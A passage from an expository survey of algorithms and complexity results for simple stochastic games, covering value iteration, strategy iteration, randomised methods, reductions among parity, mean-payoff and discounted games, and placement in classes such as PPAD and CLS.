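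Without min vertices, the claimant faces only chance. This is a Markov decision problem, and linear programming solves it. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear inequalities. Dieckelmann credits this use of it to Derman, and credits Khachiyan with the first proof that linear programs take only polynomial time. The program minimises the sum of all the vertices' numbers under three conditions:

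- every number is at least 0, and the sinks have the numbers 0 and 1;
- the number at a max vertex is at least as large as each successor's number;
- the number at an average vertex is at least the average of its successors' numbers.

The true values satisfy these conditions. Any other numbers that satisfy them must be at least as large, because the expected number at the token's position can't rise, whatever the claimant does, and it ends at 1 whenever the claimant wins. So the values are the smallest numbers that satisfy the conditions. This works even if the game may never stop. For the vertex x with an edge to itself, the conditions allow any number from 1/2 to 1, and the program correctly gives 1/2.

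The four-vertex game becomes a game of this kind if the refuter always moves from d to c. The conditions are then a ≥ b, a ≥ c, b ≥ (1 + d)/2, c ≥ 1/2 and d ≥ c. The smallest numbers that satisfy them are a = b = 3/4 and c = d = 1/2. A computer can use the same program to check a strategy offered as a certificate.

Without max vertices, the refuter faces only chance. The inequalities at min and average vertices in the linear program then change direction, and the computer maximises the sum instead of minimising it. If the game can go on forever, the computer must first find the vertices with value 0. For example, a min vertex may have one edge to itself and another to the 1-sink. The refuter wins by following the self-loop forever, so the vertex has value 0. But the inequalities only require its number to be at most itself and at most 1, so maximising the sum would set it to 1.

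To find the vertices with value 0, a computer works backwards from the 1-sink. It marks an average vertex when at least one successor is marked, and a min vertex when both are. The unmarked vertices have value 0, and the program gives the values of the others. Dieckelmann omits the marking step, but this makes no difference in stopping games.

Littman, Dean and Kaelbling caution in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that a theoretically efficient method can still be too slow for large problems in practice. The problem's classification, though, depends only on whether a polynomial-time method exists.

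Combining the two linear programs does not solve the full game. In the four-vertex game, the combined conditions would be a ≥ b, a ≥ c, b = (1 + d)/2, c = 1/2, d ≤ a and d ≤ c. Minimising the sum lowers d to 0 and makes a and b equal to 1/2. Maximising it gives the correct d but raises a to 1. The true value of a max vertex is the smallest number that its conditions allow and the true value of a min vertex is the largest, so neither minimising nor maximising the sum works for both.

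### Why games against nature are still hard

Linear programming solves any explicit game between a claimant and chance in polynomial time. Papadimitriou's games have the same two players but are PSPACE-complete. This is possible because those games are described succinctly and can become exponentially larger when written out as graphs.

The earlier formula ∃x Ry ∃z Rw, with its three brackets, becomes a tree with one vertex for x, two for y, four for z and eight for w. Its sixteen endings lead to the sinks. The vertices for x and z are max vertices, and the others are average vertices. Solving the linear program for these 15 vertices quickly gives the value 3/4. But the same construction turns a formula with 50 variables into a graph with 2⁵⁰ − 1 vertices, or about 10¹⁵. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph therefore takes time exponential in the length of the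 formula.

The certificate for the formula with 50 variables would also grow, to a list of about 10¹⁵ values, so Condon's proof doesn't place stochastic satisfiability in NP or coNP.

Replacing the refuter with a random player therefore leaves games on formulas PSPACE-complete. On a graph that already has coin-flip vertices, the same replacement turns a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm into one that linear programming can solve.

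## Algorithms for simple stochastic games, 1966–2026

Linear programming does not solve games with both players and chance. In 1993 Condon described a quadratic program for them, which keeps the linear conditions but minimises a sum of products. For the four-vertex game of the previous section, the quantity to minimise is

(a − b)(a − c) + (a − d)(c − d).

The conditions make a at least as large as b and c, and d no larger than a or c, so neither product can be negative. The sum is 0 only if a and d each equal one of their own successors, and then all the local equations hold. The correct values give 0, while the two wrong answers that linear programming produced give 1/4 and 1/8.

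However, minimising sums of products is NP-hard in general, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the quadratic programs that come from games. *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)* (Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues, 2020) lists quadratic programming, value iteration and strategy iteration as the three known classes of algorithm. Most of the progress since 1966 has come from variants of the last two.

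### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with 1 at the 1-sink and 0 everywhere else. In each round, it replaces every vertex's number with the maximum, minimum or average of its successors' numbers from the previous round. After t rounds, the number at a vertex is the claimant's best chance of winning within t moves. The first three rounds on the four-vertex game are as follows.

| Round | a (max) | b (average) | c (average) | d (min) |
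|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Round 4 raises b to 3/4, round 5 raises a to 3/4, and the numbers are then exact. In most games with loops, the numbers only approach the values. It is also hard to know when to stop, because a number can stay the same for several rounds and then rise, as the number at a does after staying at 1/2 from round 2 to round 4.

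The number of rounds can be exponential. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen analyse a family of games, similar to an earlier example of Condon's, in which r average vertices form a row. Heads moves the token one step forward, tails sends it back to the first vertex, and heads at the last vertex sends it to the 1-sink. The claimant wins with probability 1, but this requires r consecutive heads, which take 2^(r+1) − 2 tosses on average. With 20 vertices that is about 2.1 million tosses, and the number at the first vertex does not reach 1/2 until about round 1.45 million.

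A common rule is to stop when the estimates barely change from one round to the next. If the limit on the change is one in a million, value iteration stops after round 20 on this game. Its estimate for the start is 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million, although the true value is 1.

Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, describe a safer rule. A second run starts from 1 at every vertex except the 0-sink and approaches the values from above. When the two runs differ by at most 2ε at every vertex, their midpoint is within ε of the true value. On the four-vertex game, three rounds from above give a = 1, so the true value of a lies between 1/2 and 1. Two more rounds of each run settle it at 3/4.

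This works only if the local equations have a single solution, and they may have more than one if play can go on forever. For example, the max vertex x from the previous section has one edge to itself and one to c, which has value 1/2. The run that starts from above keeps x at 1 forever, because x is its own best successor. Condon's chains of coins would remove the problem but make the game much larger.

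Since 2018, researchers have developed corrections that work on the original graph. The algorithm finds groups of vertices where the token could stay forever and lowers the claimant's upper bound there to the upper bound of the best exit. The claimant loses by staying at x, so x is worth at most c, and the upper bound for x drops to 1/2.

Phalakarn and Hasuo extend the two-sided method to stochastic parity games, in which play never ends and the smallest number the token visits infinitely often decides the winner. Endless play can favour either player, so the algorithm must correct both bounds. In each round it computes the regions where one player can win with certainty and uses them to adjust the bounds. Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that the bounds converge to the values.

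### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration searches through strategies instead of approximating values. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp published a version for a related class of games in 1966, building on Ronald Howard's policy iteration for a single player facing chance. For simple stochastic games, it works like this:

1. Choose any positional strategy for the claimant.
2. Find the refuter's best reply, which is a one-player problem, and compute the resulting winning probability at every vertex.
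3. At each max vertex, switch to the other successor if its probability is higher, and keep the present choice if the two are equal.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when step 3 changes nothing.

Suppose the claimant starts with the move from a to c in the four-vertex game. Whatever the refuter does at d, the probabilities are 1/2 at a, c and d, and 3/4 at b. Since b is better than c, the claimant switches to b. The refuter's best reply is now to move from d to c, and the probability at a becomes 3/4. No further switch helps, so the algorithm stops after one switch with the exact values.

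In a stopping game, a round of switches never lowers the claimant's probability of winning from any vertex. Under the new strategy, each move from a max vertex leads to a successor whose old probability is at least as high. Moves from average vertices keep the expected old probability the same, and moves from min vertices cannot lower it, because the refuter was already replying optimally. The claimant therefore wins at least as often as before, and strictly more often from any vertex where the strategy changed. No strategy can recur, and there are finitely many, so the algorithm stops. The local equations then hold at every vertex, so the probabilities are the values of the game.

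Keeping the current choice in a tie matters if the game can go on forever. In the earlier example of two max vertices that each lead to the other and to the 1-sink, switching both moves in a tie would create a loop and lose the game.

An algorithm that improves the refuter's strategy can get stuck in such games. Take the earlier min vertex with edges to itself and the 1-sink. If the refuter begins by moving to the sink, the vertex has the value 1, so staying at the vertex looks no better than moving to the sink, although staying would win. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, notes that in games without discounting, a poor strategy may have no visible improvement. The usual remedy is to compare strategies by a second number as well as their values.

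Strategy iteration finishes immediately on the row of coins on which value iteration is slow, because no player has a choice to make there. On other games, it may go through a large number of strategies. Howard's rule makes the best available switch at every vertex in each round. In 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games without chance on which strategy iteration takes exponentially many rounds. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) report in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* that his result carries over to stochastic games without discounting. John Fearnley then found a family of games with one player and chance on which Howard's rule takes exponentially many rounds.

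Linear programming solves Fearnley's games in polynomial time because they have only one player. These lower bounds show that a particular rule for choosing switches can be slow, but they do not rule out a better rule or show that the games themselves are hard.

### When play is likely to stop

Friedmann's bound does not apply if the game has a fixed chance of stopping at every move. Economists express the same idea with a discount factor γ, multiplying a cost by γ for each move before it falls due. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance of the game ending at each move.

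For a game with n positions and m available moves, Hansen and colleagues proved that strategy iteration with Howard's rule ends within

(m + 1) × (1 + log_(1/γ)(n²/(1 − γ)))

rounds. When γ is fixed this makes the algorithm strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on n and m and not on how many digits the costs and probabilities have. Yinyu Ye had recently proved a somewhat weaker bound for one player by using linear programming. No comparable linear program is known for two players, so Hansen and colleagues replaced that part of the proof with direct arguments about the game.

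Their proof shows that strategy iteration permanently eliminates moves. They measure a strategy's error by adding up, over all positions, the differences between its values and the optimal ones. Any later strategy that still contained the current strategy's most harmful move, judged by the optimal values, would have at least (1 − γ)/n of the current error. But strategy iteration converges to the optimal values at least as fast as value iteration, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ in each round. After log_(1/γ)(n²/(1 − γ)) rounds, the remaining error is too small for the harmful move to be in use. Each stretch of this length therefore eliminates at least one of the m moves.

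For 100 positions with two moves each, the bound is about 22,000 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 277,000 at γ = 0.99, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to choose one move at each position. But the bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. Condon's conversion for a game of this size uses chains of 400 coins, which give each edge a stopping chance of only 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. With a discount factor that close to 1, the bound is about 10¹²⁵ rounds, far more than the number of strategies, so the theorem leaves Condon's question open.

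Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, remove the dependence on γ for "forward" games. In these games, every move leads to a known next position, and each loop contains moves by only one player. Mei and colleagues study a version of strategy iteration that makes one switch at a time, like the simplex method for linear programs. They prove that it needs at most on the order of n⁶m⁴ log⁴ n switches, even if the algorithm has no information about the structure of the loops.

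An algorithm that uses this structure can start with the parts of the graph that play cannot leave and work backwards, solving a one-player problem at each step. This lowers the bound to the order of n³m² log² n. For 100 positions and 200 moves, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from about 10²¹ to about 4 × 10¹⁰.

These games contain no coins, so the result does not cover Condon's games. Even if the players controlled its coins, the four-vertex game would fall outside the class when a and d belong to different players, because its loop would then include moves by both players. Mei and colleagues give chess and Go as examples of forward games, but n counts every position, so the theorem does not make these games practical to solve.

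### Randomness inside the algorithm

The fastest general algorithms toss coins themselves. In 1995 Walter Ludwig adapted a randomised method for linear programming to simple stochastic games in which each of the claimant's n vertices has two moves. The algorithm begins with any strategy for the claimant and proceeds recursively:

1. Pick one of the claimant's vertices at random and temporarily delete the move that the strategy does not use there.
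2. Solve the remaining game by the same method. It has one decision fewer.
3. Put the deleted move back. If switching to it would not improve the strategy just found, that strategy is optimal.
4. Otherwise make the switch and solve the whole game again from the improved strategy.

Two recursive calls on almost the whole game would normally take exponential time, but the second call is usually much easier because improving the strategy has already settled several decisions.

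To see why, score each strategy by the sum of its values over all vertices, and suppose the claimant has three vertices with one unused move each. Without the unused move at the first vertex, the best score is 4. Without the one at the second it is 6, and without the one at the third it is 7. If the algorithm happens to delete the second move, its first call finds a strategy with a score of 6, and putting the move back raises the score above 6. From then on, every strategy the algorithm adopts must contain the first and second moves, since no strategy that lacks either scores more than 6. Only the third vertex remains undecided. The algorithm doesn't detect this, but its later improvements can no longer change the moves at the other two.

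In general, rank the unused moves by the best score possible without them. If the algorithm deletes the i-th move in this order and later switches to it, at least i vertices are settled. Each i from 1 to n is equally likely, so the expected number of strategies that the algorithm visits is at most F(n), where F(0) = 1 and

F(n) = F(n − 1) + (F(n − 1) + F(n − 2) + … + F(0))/n.

The first term covers the first call, and the average covers the second. This gives F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3.5 and F(3) ≈ 5.7. Bernd Gärtner showed in 2002 that F(n) is always below e^(2√n). For 100 vertices, F is about 28 million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ strategies. Such growth, which complexity theorists call subexponential, is faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2ⁿ. The bound holds for every game because the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices.

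Henrik Björklund and Sergei Vorobyov extended the method to games with any number of moves per vertex. Nir Halman explained why it works for so many games by showing that simple stochastic games and several related games are LP-type problems. In these problems, as in linear programming, a small set of constraints determines the optimum. The moves correspond to the constraints, and a strategy to that small set. General algorithms for LP-type problems therefore solve all of these games.

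For m moves in total, the analysis of this more general algorithm gave a running time of e^O(√(n ln(m/√n))). If every vertex has three moves, then m = 3n and the logarithm grows with n, so the bound is noticeably worse than Ludwig's. In July 2026 Zwick improved the bound to e^O(√(n ln(m/n))) without changing the algorithm, which he calls Random-Action-Removal. With m = 3n the logarithm is then constant, and the running time is e^O(√n), as it is for two moves per vertex.

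The improvement comes from a property that general LP-type problems lack. Each move belongs to one vertex, and a strategy uses exactly one move per vertex, so settling a decision removes all the other moves at that vertex from the search. Zwick's recurrence therefore depends on both the number of undecided vertices and the number of moves beyond two per vertex. For 100 vertices with three moves each, the expected number of improvement steps is below e^(2√200), or about 2 × 10¹², while there are 3¹⁰⁰ strategies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The hard part was solving the recurrence for larger numbers of moves, which Zwick did with help from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

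Hansen and Zwick had already proved a bound of the same form in 2015 with a much more complicated algorithm, so the main improvements are a simpler method and better constants. Zwick describes Random-Action-Removal as the fastest known algorithm for the general problem. All known deterministic algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, even when every vertex has only two moves.

### Games with few random vertices

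Simple stochastic games are easy to solve when they have no random vertices, and Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn showed in *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices* that they remain manageable when they have only a few. Between two visits to random vertices, the players compete only over which random vertex comes next. If they knew the order of the random vertices' values, they could settle this contest without calculating probabilities. The claimant would steer towards the highest-ranked vertex possible, and the refuter would try to prevent it.

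The algorithm therefore tries every ranking. For each one, it finds both players' moves by working backwards from the top of the ranking. It then computes the winning probability at each random vertex from a system of linear equations, and accepts the ranking if it passes two tests:

- the probabilities come out in the order that the ranking assumed;
- every random vertex has some chance of leading directly to a region with a higher rank, where the 1-sink has the highest rank of all.

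The four-vertex game has two random vertices, b and c. If c ranks above b, the claimant moves from a to c, and the probabilities of reaching the 1-sink are 1/2 at c and 3/4 at b, which contradicts the ranking. If b ranks above c, the claimant moves from a to b and the refuter from d to c. The probabilities are then 3/4 at b and 1/2 at c, which matches the ranking, and both random vertices can lead straight to the 1-sink. The algorithm therefore accepts this ranking, and the strategies it has found are optimal.

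The second test excludes rankings in which the claimant relies on the refuter to leave a loop that the refuter could continue forever. It replaces Condon's stopping condition, so the algorithm can work on the original graph. A graph with r random vertices has r! rankings, and each takes polynomial time to test. Ten random vertices give about 3.6 million rankings, which are few enough to test, but twenty give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

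Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen reduced the factor r! to roughly 2^r with a modified value iteration. Each round treats the current estimates at the average vertices as fixed payoffs and solves the rest of the game exactly by working backwards. It then replaces the estimate at each average vertex with the average of its successors' values. Long paths through max and min vertices therefore no longer require extra rounds.

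They proved that the row of coins described earlier is the slowest possible game for this method. Starting from any game with r average vertices, they redirect edges one by one, never speeding up convergence, until only the row of coins remains, so an upper bound for the row applies to every game. A simpler argument gives a bound of about 3.5r² × 2^r rounds, and the comparison with the row lowers it to about 7r × 2^r.

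The result is still an approximation, but the exact values are fractions with denominators of at most 4^r. Once the error is small enough, the algorithm finishes by rounding each estimate up to the nearest such fraction. In the four-vertex game, the denominators are at most 16, so an estimate of 0.748 would become 3/4.

With ten average vertices the algorithm runs for about 72,000 rounds, and with twenty for about 147 million, regardless of how many max and min vertices the graph has. The running time is of order r2^r(r log r + n), where n is the number of vertices. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, so an easy game takes nearly as long as a hard one. Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen also showed that a version of strategy iteration, which may stop early, finishes within 2^r times a polynomial in n. Both results are for fair coins. For other probabilities, the running time of their algorithm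 grows exponentially with the number of digits in the probabilities, unlike that of Gimbert and Horn's algorithm.

The following table summarises the main bounds, where n is the number of decision vertices, m the number of moves and r the number of random vertices. In the rows for 2010, 2011 and the forward games, n is instead the total number of vertices.

| Method | Year | Bound | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
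| Strategy iteration (Hoffman and Karp) | 1966 | Exponentially many rounds in the worst case | No discounting, Howard's rule |
| Random deletion of moves (Ludwig) | 1995 | e^O(√n) expected time | Two moves per vertex |
| The same for more moves (Björklund and Vorobyov) | 2005 | e^O(√(n ln(m/√n))) expected time | None |
| Ranking of random vertices (Gimbert and Horn) | 2007 | r! times a polynomial | Polynomial if r is fixed |
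| Strategy iteration (Hansen and colleagues) | 2010 | O((m/(1 − γ)) log(n/(1 − γ))) rounds | Polynomial if γ is fixed |
| Modified value iteration (Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen) | 2011 | O(r2^r(r log r + n)) time | Fair coins |
| Random-Action-Removal (Zwick) | 2026 | e^O(√(n ln(m/n))) expected time | None |
| One-switch strategy iteration (Mei and colleagues) | 2026 | O(n⁶m⁴ log⁴ n) steps | No chance moves, no loop shared by both players |

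### Performance in practice

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to which method is fastest on ordinary games. Howard's rule has exponential worst cases, yet Zwick notes that it seems to work very well in practice, as the simplex method does for linear programs. A round of value iteration takes little computation because it uses only the numbers at neighbouring positions, whereas each round of strategy iteration requires solving a complete one-player game. Phalakarn and Hasuo cite experiments on stochastic parity games in which solving these one-player games took a significant part of the running time.

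Křetínský and colleagues implemented all three classes of algorithm in PRISM-games 3.0, a program for checking systems with chance and opposing players. They also proposed improvements to each class, including the first quadratic program that does not need Condon's conversion to a stopping game. In their experiments, the improvements often made a difference and sometimes sped up the algorithms significantly.

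Earlier tests had mostly used small games or games that might never stop, so in *Simple Stochastic Stopping Games* Rudich, Rudich and Rue (2024) built a generator for larger stopping games and published a test set of games with 32 to 4,096 vertices. The generator numbers the vertices, puts the sinks last, and gives every other vertex an edge to a higher-numbered one, so that each has a path to a sink. It then adds the second edges at random but rejects any that would let the players keep the token away from the sinks forever. It also removes parts of the graph that are easy to solve separately, since these would make a game look larger than it is.

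Rudich and colleagues used the set to study Hoffman and Karp's algorithm and a second algorithm by Gimbert and Horn, which improves one ranking step by step instead of trying every ranking. Gimbert and Horn knew of no game that makes this algorithm slow, and left open whether it always runs in polynomial time.

Rudich and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has produced a game on which Hoffman and Karp's algorithm needs more than a linear number of rounds. This claim is hard to reconcile with Friedmann's exponential bound as Hansen and colleagues report it. Random test games would be unlikely to reveal the conflict, because the known slow examples for strategy iteration are carefully designed. The generator can produce almost any stopping game, but a random choice of edges will rarely reproduce those examples.

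## Whether simple stochastic games are in P, 1996–2026

No known algorithm solves every simple stochastic game in polynomial time, and nobody has proved that such an algorithm can't exist. Condon's certificates make it unlikely that the problem is NP-hard, because NP would then equal coNP, but they don't provide an algorithm. Linear programming and primality testing both had short certificates for yes and no answers before anyone found polynomial-time algorithms for them. Factoring still has no known polynomial-time algorithm, even though a number's prime factors certify either answer to the question "does it have a factor between 2 and k?", and much of cryptography depends on factoring being hard.

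Proving that simple stochastic games are not in P would be a far bigger result than proving that they are, because the problem is in NP and the proof would also show that P ≠ NP. But P could differ from NP and still contain simple stochastic games. Most research has therefore gone into finding algorithms or into comparing these games with others whose status is also unsettled.

### Three games without chance

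In the three most important of these other games, two players move a token around a graph forever, with no coins:

- In a parity game, every vertex has a whole number, its priority, and the claimant wins if the smallest priority that the token visits infinitely often is even.
- In a mean-payoff game, the refuter pays the claimant a reward for each move, which may be negative, and the score is the long-run average reward per move.
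- In a discounted game, the reward for each move counts λ times as much as it would have one move earlier, for a fixed λ below 1. The score is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − λ, so a constant reward of 3 gives a score of 3.

Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) uses the largest priority instead of the smallest, which makes no real difference. Parity games matter in software verification because checking whether a system meets a specification in certain logics amounts to solving a parity game.

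All three games have optimal positional strategies and lie in NP ∩ coNP. Mean-payoff games also have an algorithm that is fast when the rewards are small. In *The Complexity of Mean Payoff Games* (1996), Zwick and Paterson start from Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's result that the value v stays the same if play stops at the first repeated vertex and the score is the average reward around the resulting cycle.

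If the token makes exactly k moves and the players compete over the total reward, a computer can find the total under optimal play by working backwards one move at a time. The claimant can guarantee nearly kv by playing as in the game that stops at the first cycle. Removing each cycle as the path closes it leaves at most n moves, where n is the number of vertices, and each removed cycle has an average reward of at least v. If no reward exceeds W in absolute value, the total is therefore at least kv − 2nW. By the same argument, the refuter can keep the total to at most kv + 2nW.

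Dividing the total by k gives v with an error of at most 2nW/k. With k = 4n²W the error is at most 1/(2n), which is small enough to tell whether v is positive, negative or zero, because v is a fraction with a denominator of at most n. For 100 vertices and rewards of up to 1,000, that takes 40 million rounds, which is feasible on a computer. But each extra digit in the rewards multiplies the number of rounds by ten. Complexity theorists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, since its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits.

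### From priorities to rewards to coins

Each of these games can be translated into the next in polynomial time, and discounted games can be translated into simple stochastic games. An algorithm for simple stochastic games would therefore solve all four.

A parity game with priorities from 0 to d becomes a mean-payoff game if every move from a vertex of priority p earns a reward of n^(d−p) when p is even and −n^(d−p) when p is odd, where n is the number of vertices. With three vertices of priorities 1, 2 and 3, the rewards are −9, 3 and −1. A cycle through all three totals −7 and favours the refuter, while a cycle through the last two totals 2 and favours the claimant. In general, the reward for the smallest priority on a cycle outweighs all the others together, so it determines the sign of the average.

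The rewards are short enough to write down, but with 100 vertices and priorities from 0 to 50, the largest is 10¹⁰⁰, so the pseudo-polynomial algorithm is too slow here.

The next translation, from mean-payoff to discounted games, keeps the graph and sets the discount factor λ to 1 − 1/(2n³W), which changes the value by at most 1/n². Zwick and Paterson arrange the graph so that the players alternate, which makes every cycle's length even. The possible values are therefore far enough apart for rounding to recover the correct one.

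The last translation replaces discounting with a chance of stopping. It first shifts and scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then routes each move through a random vertex. For a move with scaled reward w, this vertex sends the token to the move's original destination with probability λ, to the 1-sink with probability (1 − λ)w, and to the 0-sink with probability (1 − λ)(1 − w).

Take a game with one vertex for each player. At u, the claimant can stay for a reward of 0 or move to v for a reward of 4. At v, the refuter can stay and pay 1 or move back to u and pay nothing. Moving back is free at first, but the claimant then collects 4 on the next move, an average of 2. The refuter does better by staying, so the long-run average is 1. With λ = 0.9, the discounted value is 1 at v and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 at u. The translated game has these probabilities:

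| Move | Reward | Scaled reward | To the 1-sink | To the 0-sink | To the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u to u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| u to v | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| v to v | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| v to u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the refuter always stays at v, the claimant wins from v with probability 0.025/0.1 = 0.25 and from u with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. Multiplying these probabilities by 4 gives the discounted values 1 and 1.3. The translation works for every discounted game because the two games have the same local equations, and those equations have only one solution.

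For 100 vertices and rewards of up to 1,000, the chance of stopping is one in two billion. Condon's method of simulating unequal probabilities with fair coins would need a number of vertices that grows with the denominator of that probability. Zwick and Paterson replaced it with a method in which the number of vertices grows only with the number of binary digits in the denominator, about 31 in this case.

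### Equivalences between games with chance

Zwick and Paterson conjectured that mean-payoff games are in P and believed them to be strictly easier than simple stochastic games. Nobody knows a polynomial-time translation from simple stochastic games to mean-payoff games. However, Gurvich and Miltersen showed in 2008 that mean-payoff games with coin tosses and simple stochastic games are equally hard.

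One half of their proof is short and works by adding rewards to a simple stochastic game. A token that reaches the 1-sink stays there forever and earns 1 per move, while all other moves earn nothing. The long-run average reward is 1 if the token reaches the 1-sink and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the claimant's probability of winning.

Simple stochastic games can be translated into mean-payoff games with chance that use only fair coins and the rewards 0 and 1. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with chance would therefore solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time. Such an algorithm already exists for mean-payoff games without chance.

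Adding coins pushes the discount factor λ in these proofs much closer to 1. For a game with ten vertices, no chance and rewards of up to 2, Zwick and Paterson's formula gives a stopping chance of 1 in 4,000. With fair coins added, Gurvich and Miltersen's general bound gives about 1 in 10⁸⁰. That number still takes only a few hundred binary digits to write, so the translation takes polynomial time, but algorithms that are fast only when λ is well below 1 become too slow to be practical.

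In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Miltersen extended the equivalence to stochastic parity games, which are parity games with random vertices. They reduced these to simple stochastic games by way of mean-payoff and discounted games. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) skips these intermediate games. It gives every move a small chance of ending in a sink, which is the 1-sink if the move leads to a vertex of even priority and the 0-sink if the priority is odd. Smaller priorities get larger chances.

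For example, if the token alternates between vertices of priorities 1 and 2, the refuter wins the parity game. If the chance of stopping is 1/100 at the priority-1 vertex and 1/10,000 at the priority-2 vertex, the token ends in the 0-sink about 99% of the time. But if coins bring the token to priority 1 only once in a million moves, it will usually reach the 1-sink first. The ratio between the chances must therefore be large enough to account for the rarest visits possible in the graph, and much of the proof bounds how rare those visits can be. Berthon and colleagues show that an optimal strategy for the new game is also optimal for the old one. They expect the extreme probabilities to make the method inefficient in practice.

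### The quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games

In 2017 Calude, Jain and colleagues brought parity games much closer to P. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* lowered the best known running time from n^O(√n) to O(n^(log m + 6)), where n is the number of vertices and m is the number of different priorities. With 16 priorities this is n¹⁰. With 1,024 vertices and as many priorities it is n¹⁶, or about 10⁴⁸, compared with about 10⁹⁶ for n^√n. The running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent still grows with the game, but only logarithmically. *A short proof of correctness of the quasi-polynomial time algorithm* (2017) gave a separate proof that the algorithm is correct.

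The algorithm looks for a cycle whose smallest priority is even. It follows chains of vertices that the token visits in order, not necessarily consecutively, such that the smallest priority between each vertex in the chain and the next is even. A chain with more than n vertices must repeat a vertex, and the moves between the two visits to it form a cycle that favours the claimant.

The algorithm keeps one priority for each of the chain lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because storing whole chains would take too much memory. It combines shorter chains into longer ones much as a binary counter carries digits. A game with 1,000 vertices needs only about a dozen of these entries. The computer then builds a larger graph, in which each position consists of a vertex and a set of entries, and solves it by working backwards.

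This does not settle simple stochastic games, because the known translations only turn parity games into simple stochastic games. The method is also hard to adapt. In a mean-payoff game, the sum of the rewards determines whom a cycle favours, so a single number from each stretch of play is enough only if it records a total. In 2020 Nathanaël Fijalkow, Paweł Gawrychowski and Pierre Ohlmann proved that a generalisation of the structure behind the known quasi-polynomial algorithms cannot give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games.

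Coins create a further difficulty because a game's value is an average over all plays, while a summary of one play can show only whether that play is going well. A claimant whose chance of winning is 3/4 loses a quarter of all plays even when playing perfectly. Berthon and colleagues note that the 2017 method helps with the narrower question of who can win a stochastic parity game with probability 1, because that question translates into a parity game without chance. In simple stochastic games, working backwards on the graph already answers it in polynomial time.

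Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, claims to solve parity games in time O(n²(n + m)), where m is now the number of edges. The algorithm repeatedly finds and removes regions of the graph whose winner is certain. If the proof is correct, it would end a search of several decades for a polynomial-time algorithm, but the paper is a single-author preprint and needs independent checking. Even a correct proof would leave open whether mean-payoff and simple stochastic games are in P.

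### Problems that always have a solution

Finding the values of a stopping game is a search problem that always has an answer, and a computer can check any proposed answer against the local equations. The class TFNP contains the search problems with these two properties. Its subclasses differ in why a solution must exist, and simple stochastic games belong to several of them.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a line with one end must have another. A short program describes an exponentially large graph made up of separate lines and loops, and the task is to find an end other than a given one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete. Simple stochastic games are in PPAD because their values are a fixed point of the update used in value iteration, so solving them is no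 harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

Problems in PLS have solutions because a search that improves a score at every step must eventually stop. Strategy iteration is such a search. In 2011 Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (continuous local search) and showed that it contains simple stochastic games. In 2021 John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani proved that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. Finding a point where gradient descent can make no further progress is complete for CLS, so solving simple stochastic games is no harder than finding such a point.

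Fearnley, Spencer Gordon, Ruta Mehta and Savani introduced UEOPL, a smaller class within CLS, in 2018. Each of its problems can be stated as finding the end of a single line along which a score rises. Simple stochastic games belong to UEOPL because a stopping game has only one list of values. If they were PPAD-complete, PPAD would equal UEOPL, much as NP would equal coNP if they were NP-hard.

These placements are upper bounds on the difficulty of simple stochastic games. A polynomial-time algorithm for any problem complete for one of these classes would also solve simple stochastic games, but no such algorithm is known. No one has proved that simple stochastic games are complete for any of the classes. The line may be exponentially long, so a proof that it has an end does not provide a fast way to find it.

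Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, showed that approximating values remains in TFNP even when the players choose their moves at the same time. Researchers had claimed in 2004 that a yes-or-no version of this problem was in NP ∩ coNP for games whose goal is to reach a target, but others found an error in the proof. The obvious certificate is a nearly optimal strategy, but its probabilities may be so small that writing them out takes exponential space. The new proof avoids this problem and establishes the 2004 claim.

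Comparing an exact value with a threshold looks much harder in these games. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a number produced by a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Repeated squaring can give such a number exponentially many digits. In Condon's games every value is a fraction of polynomial length, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

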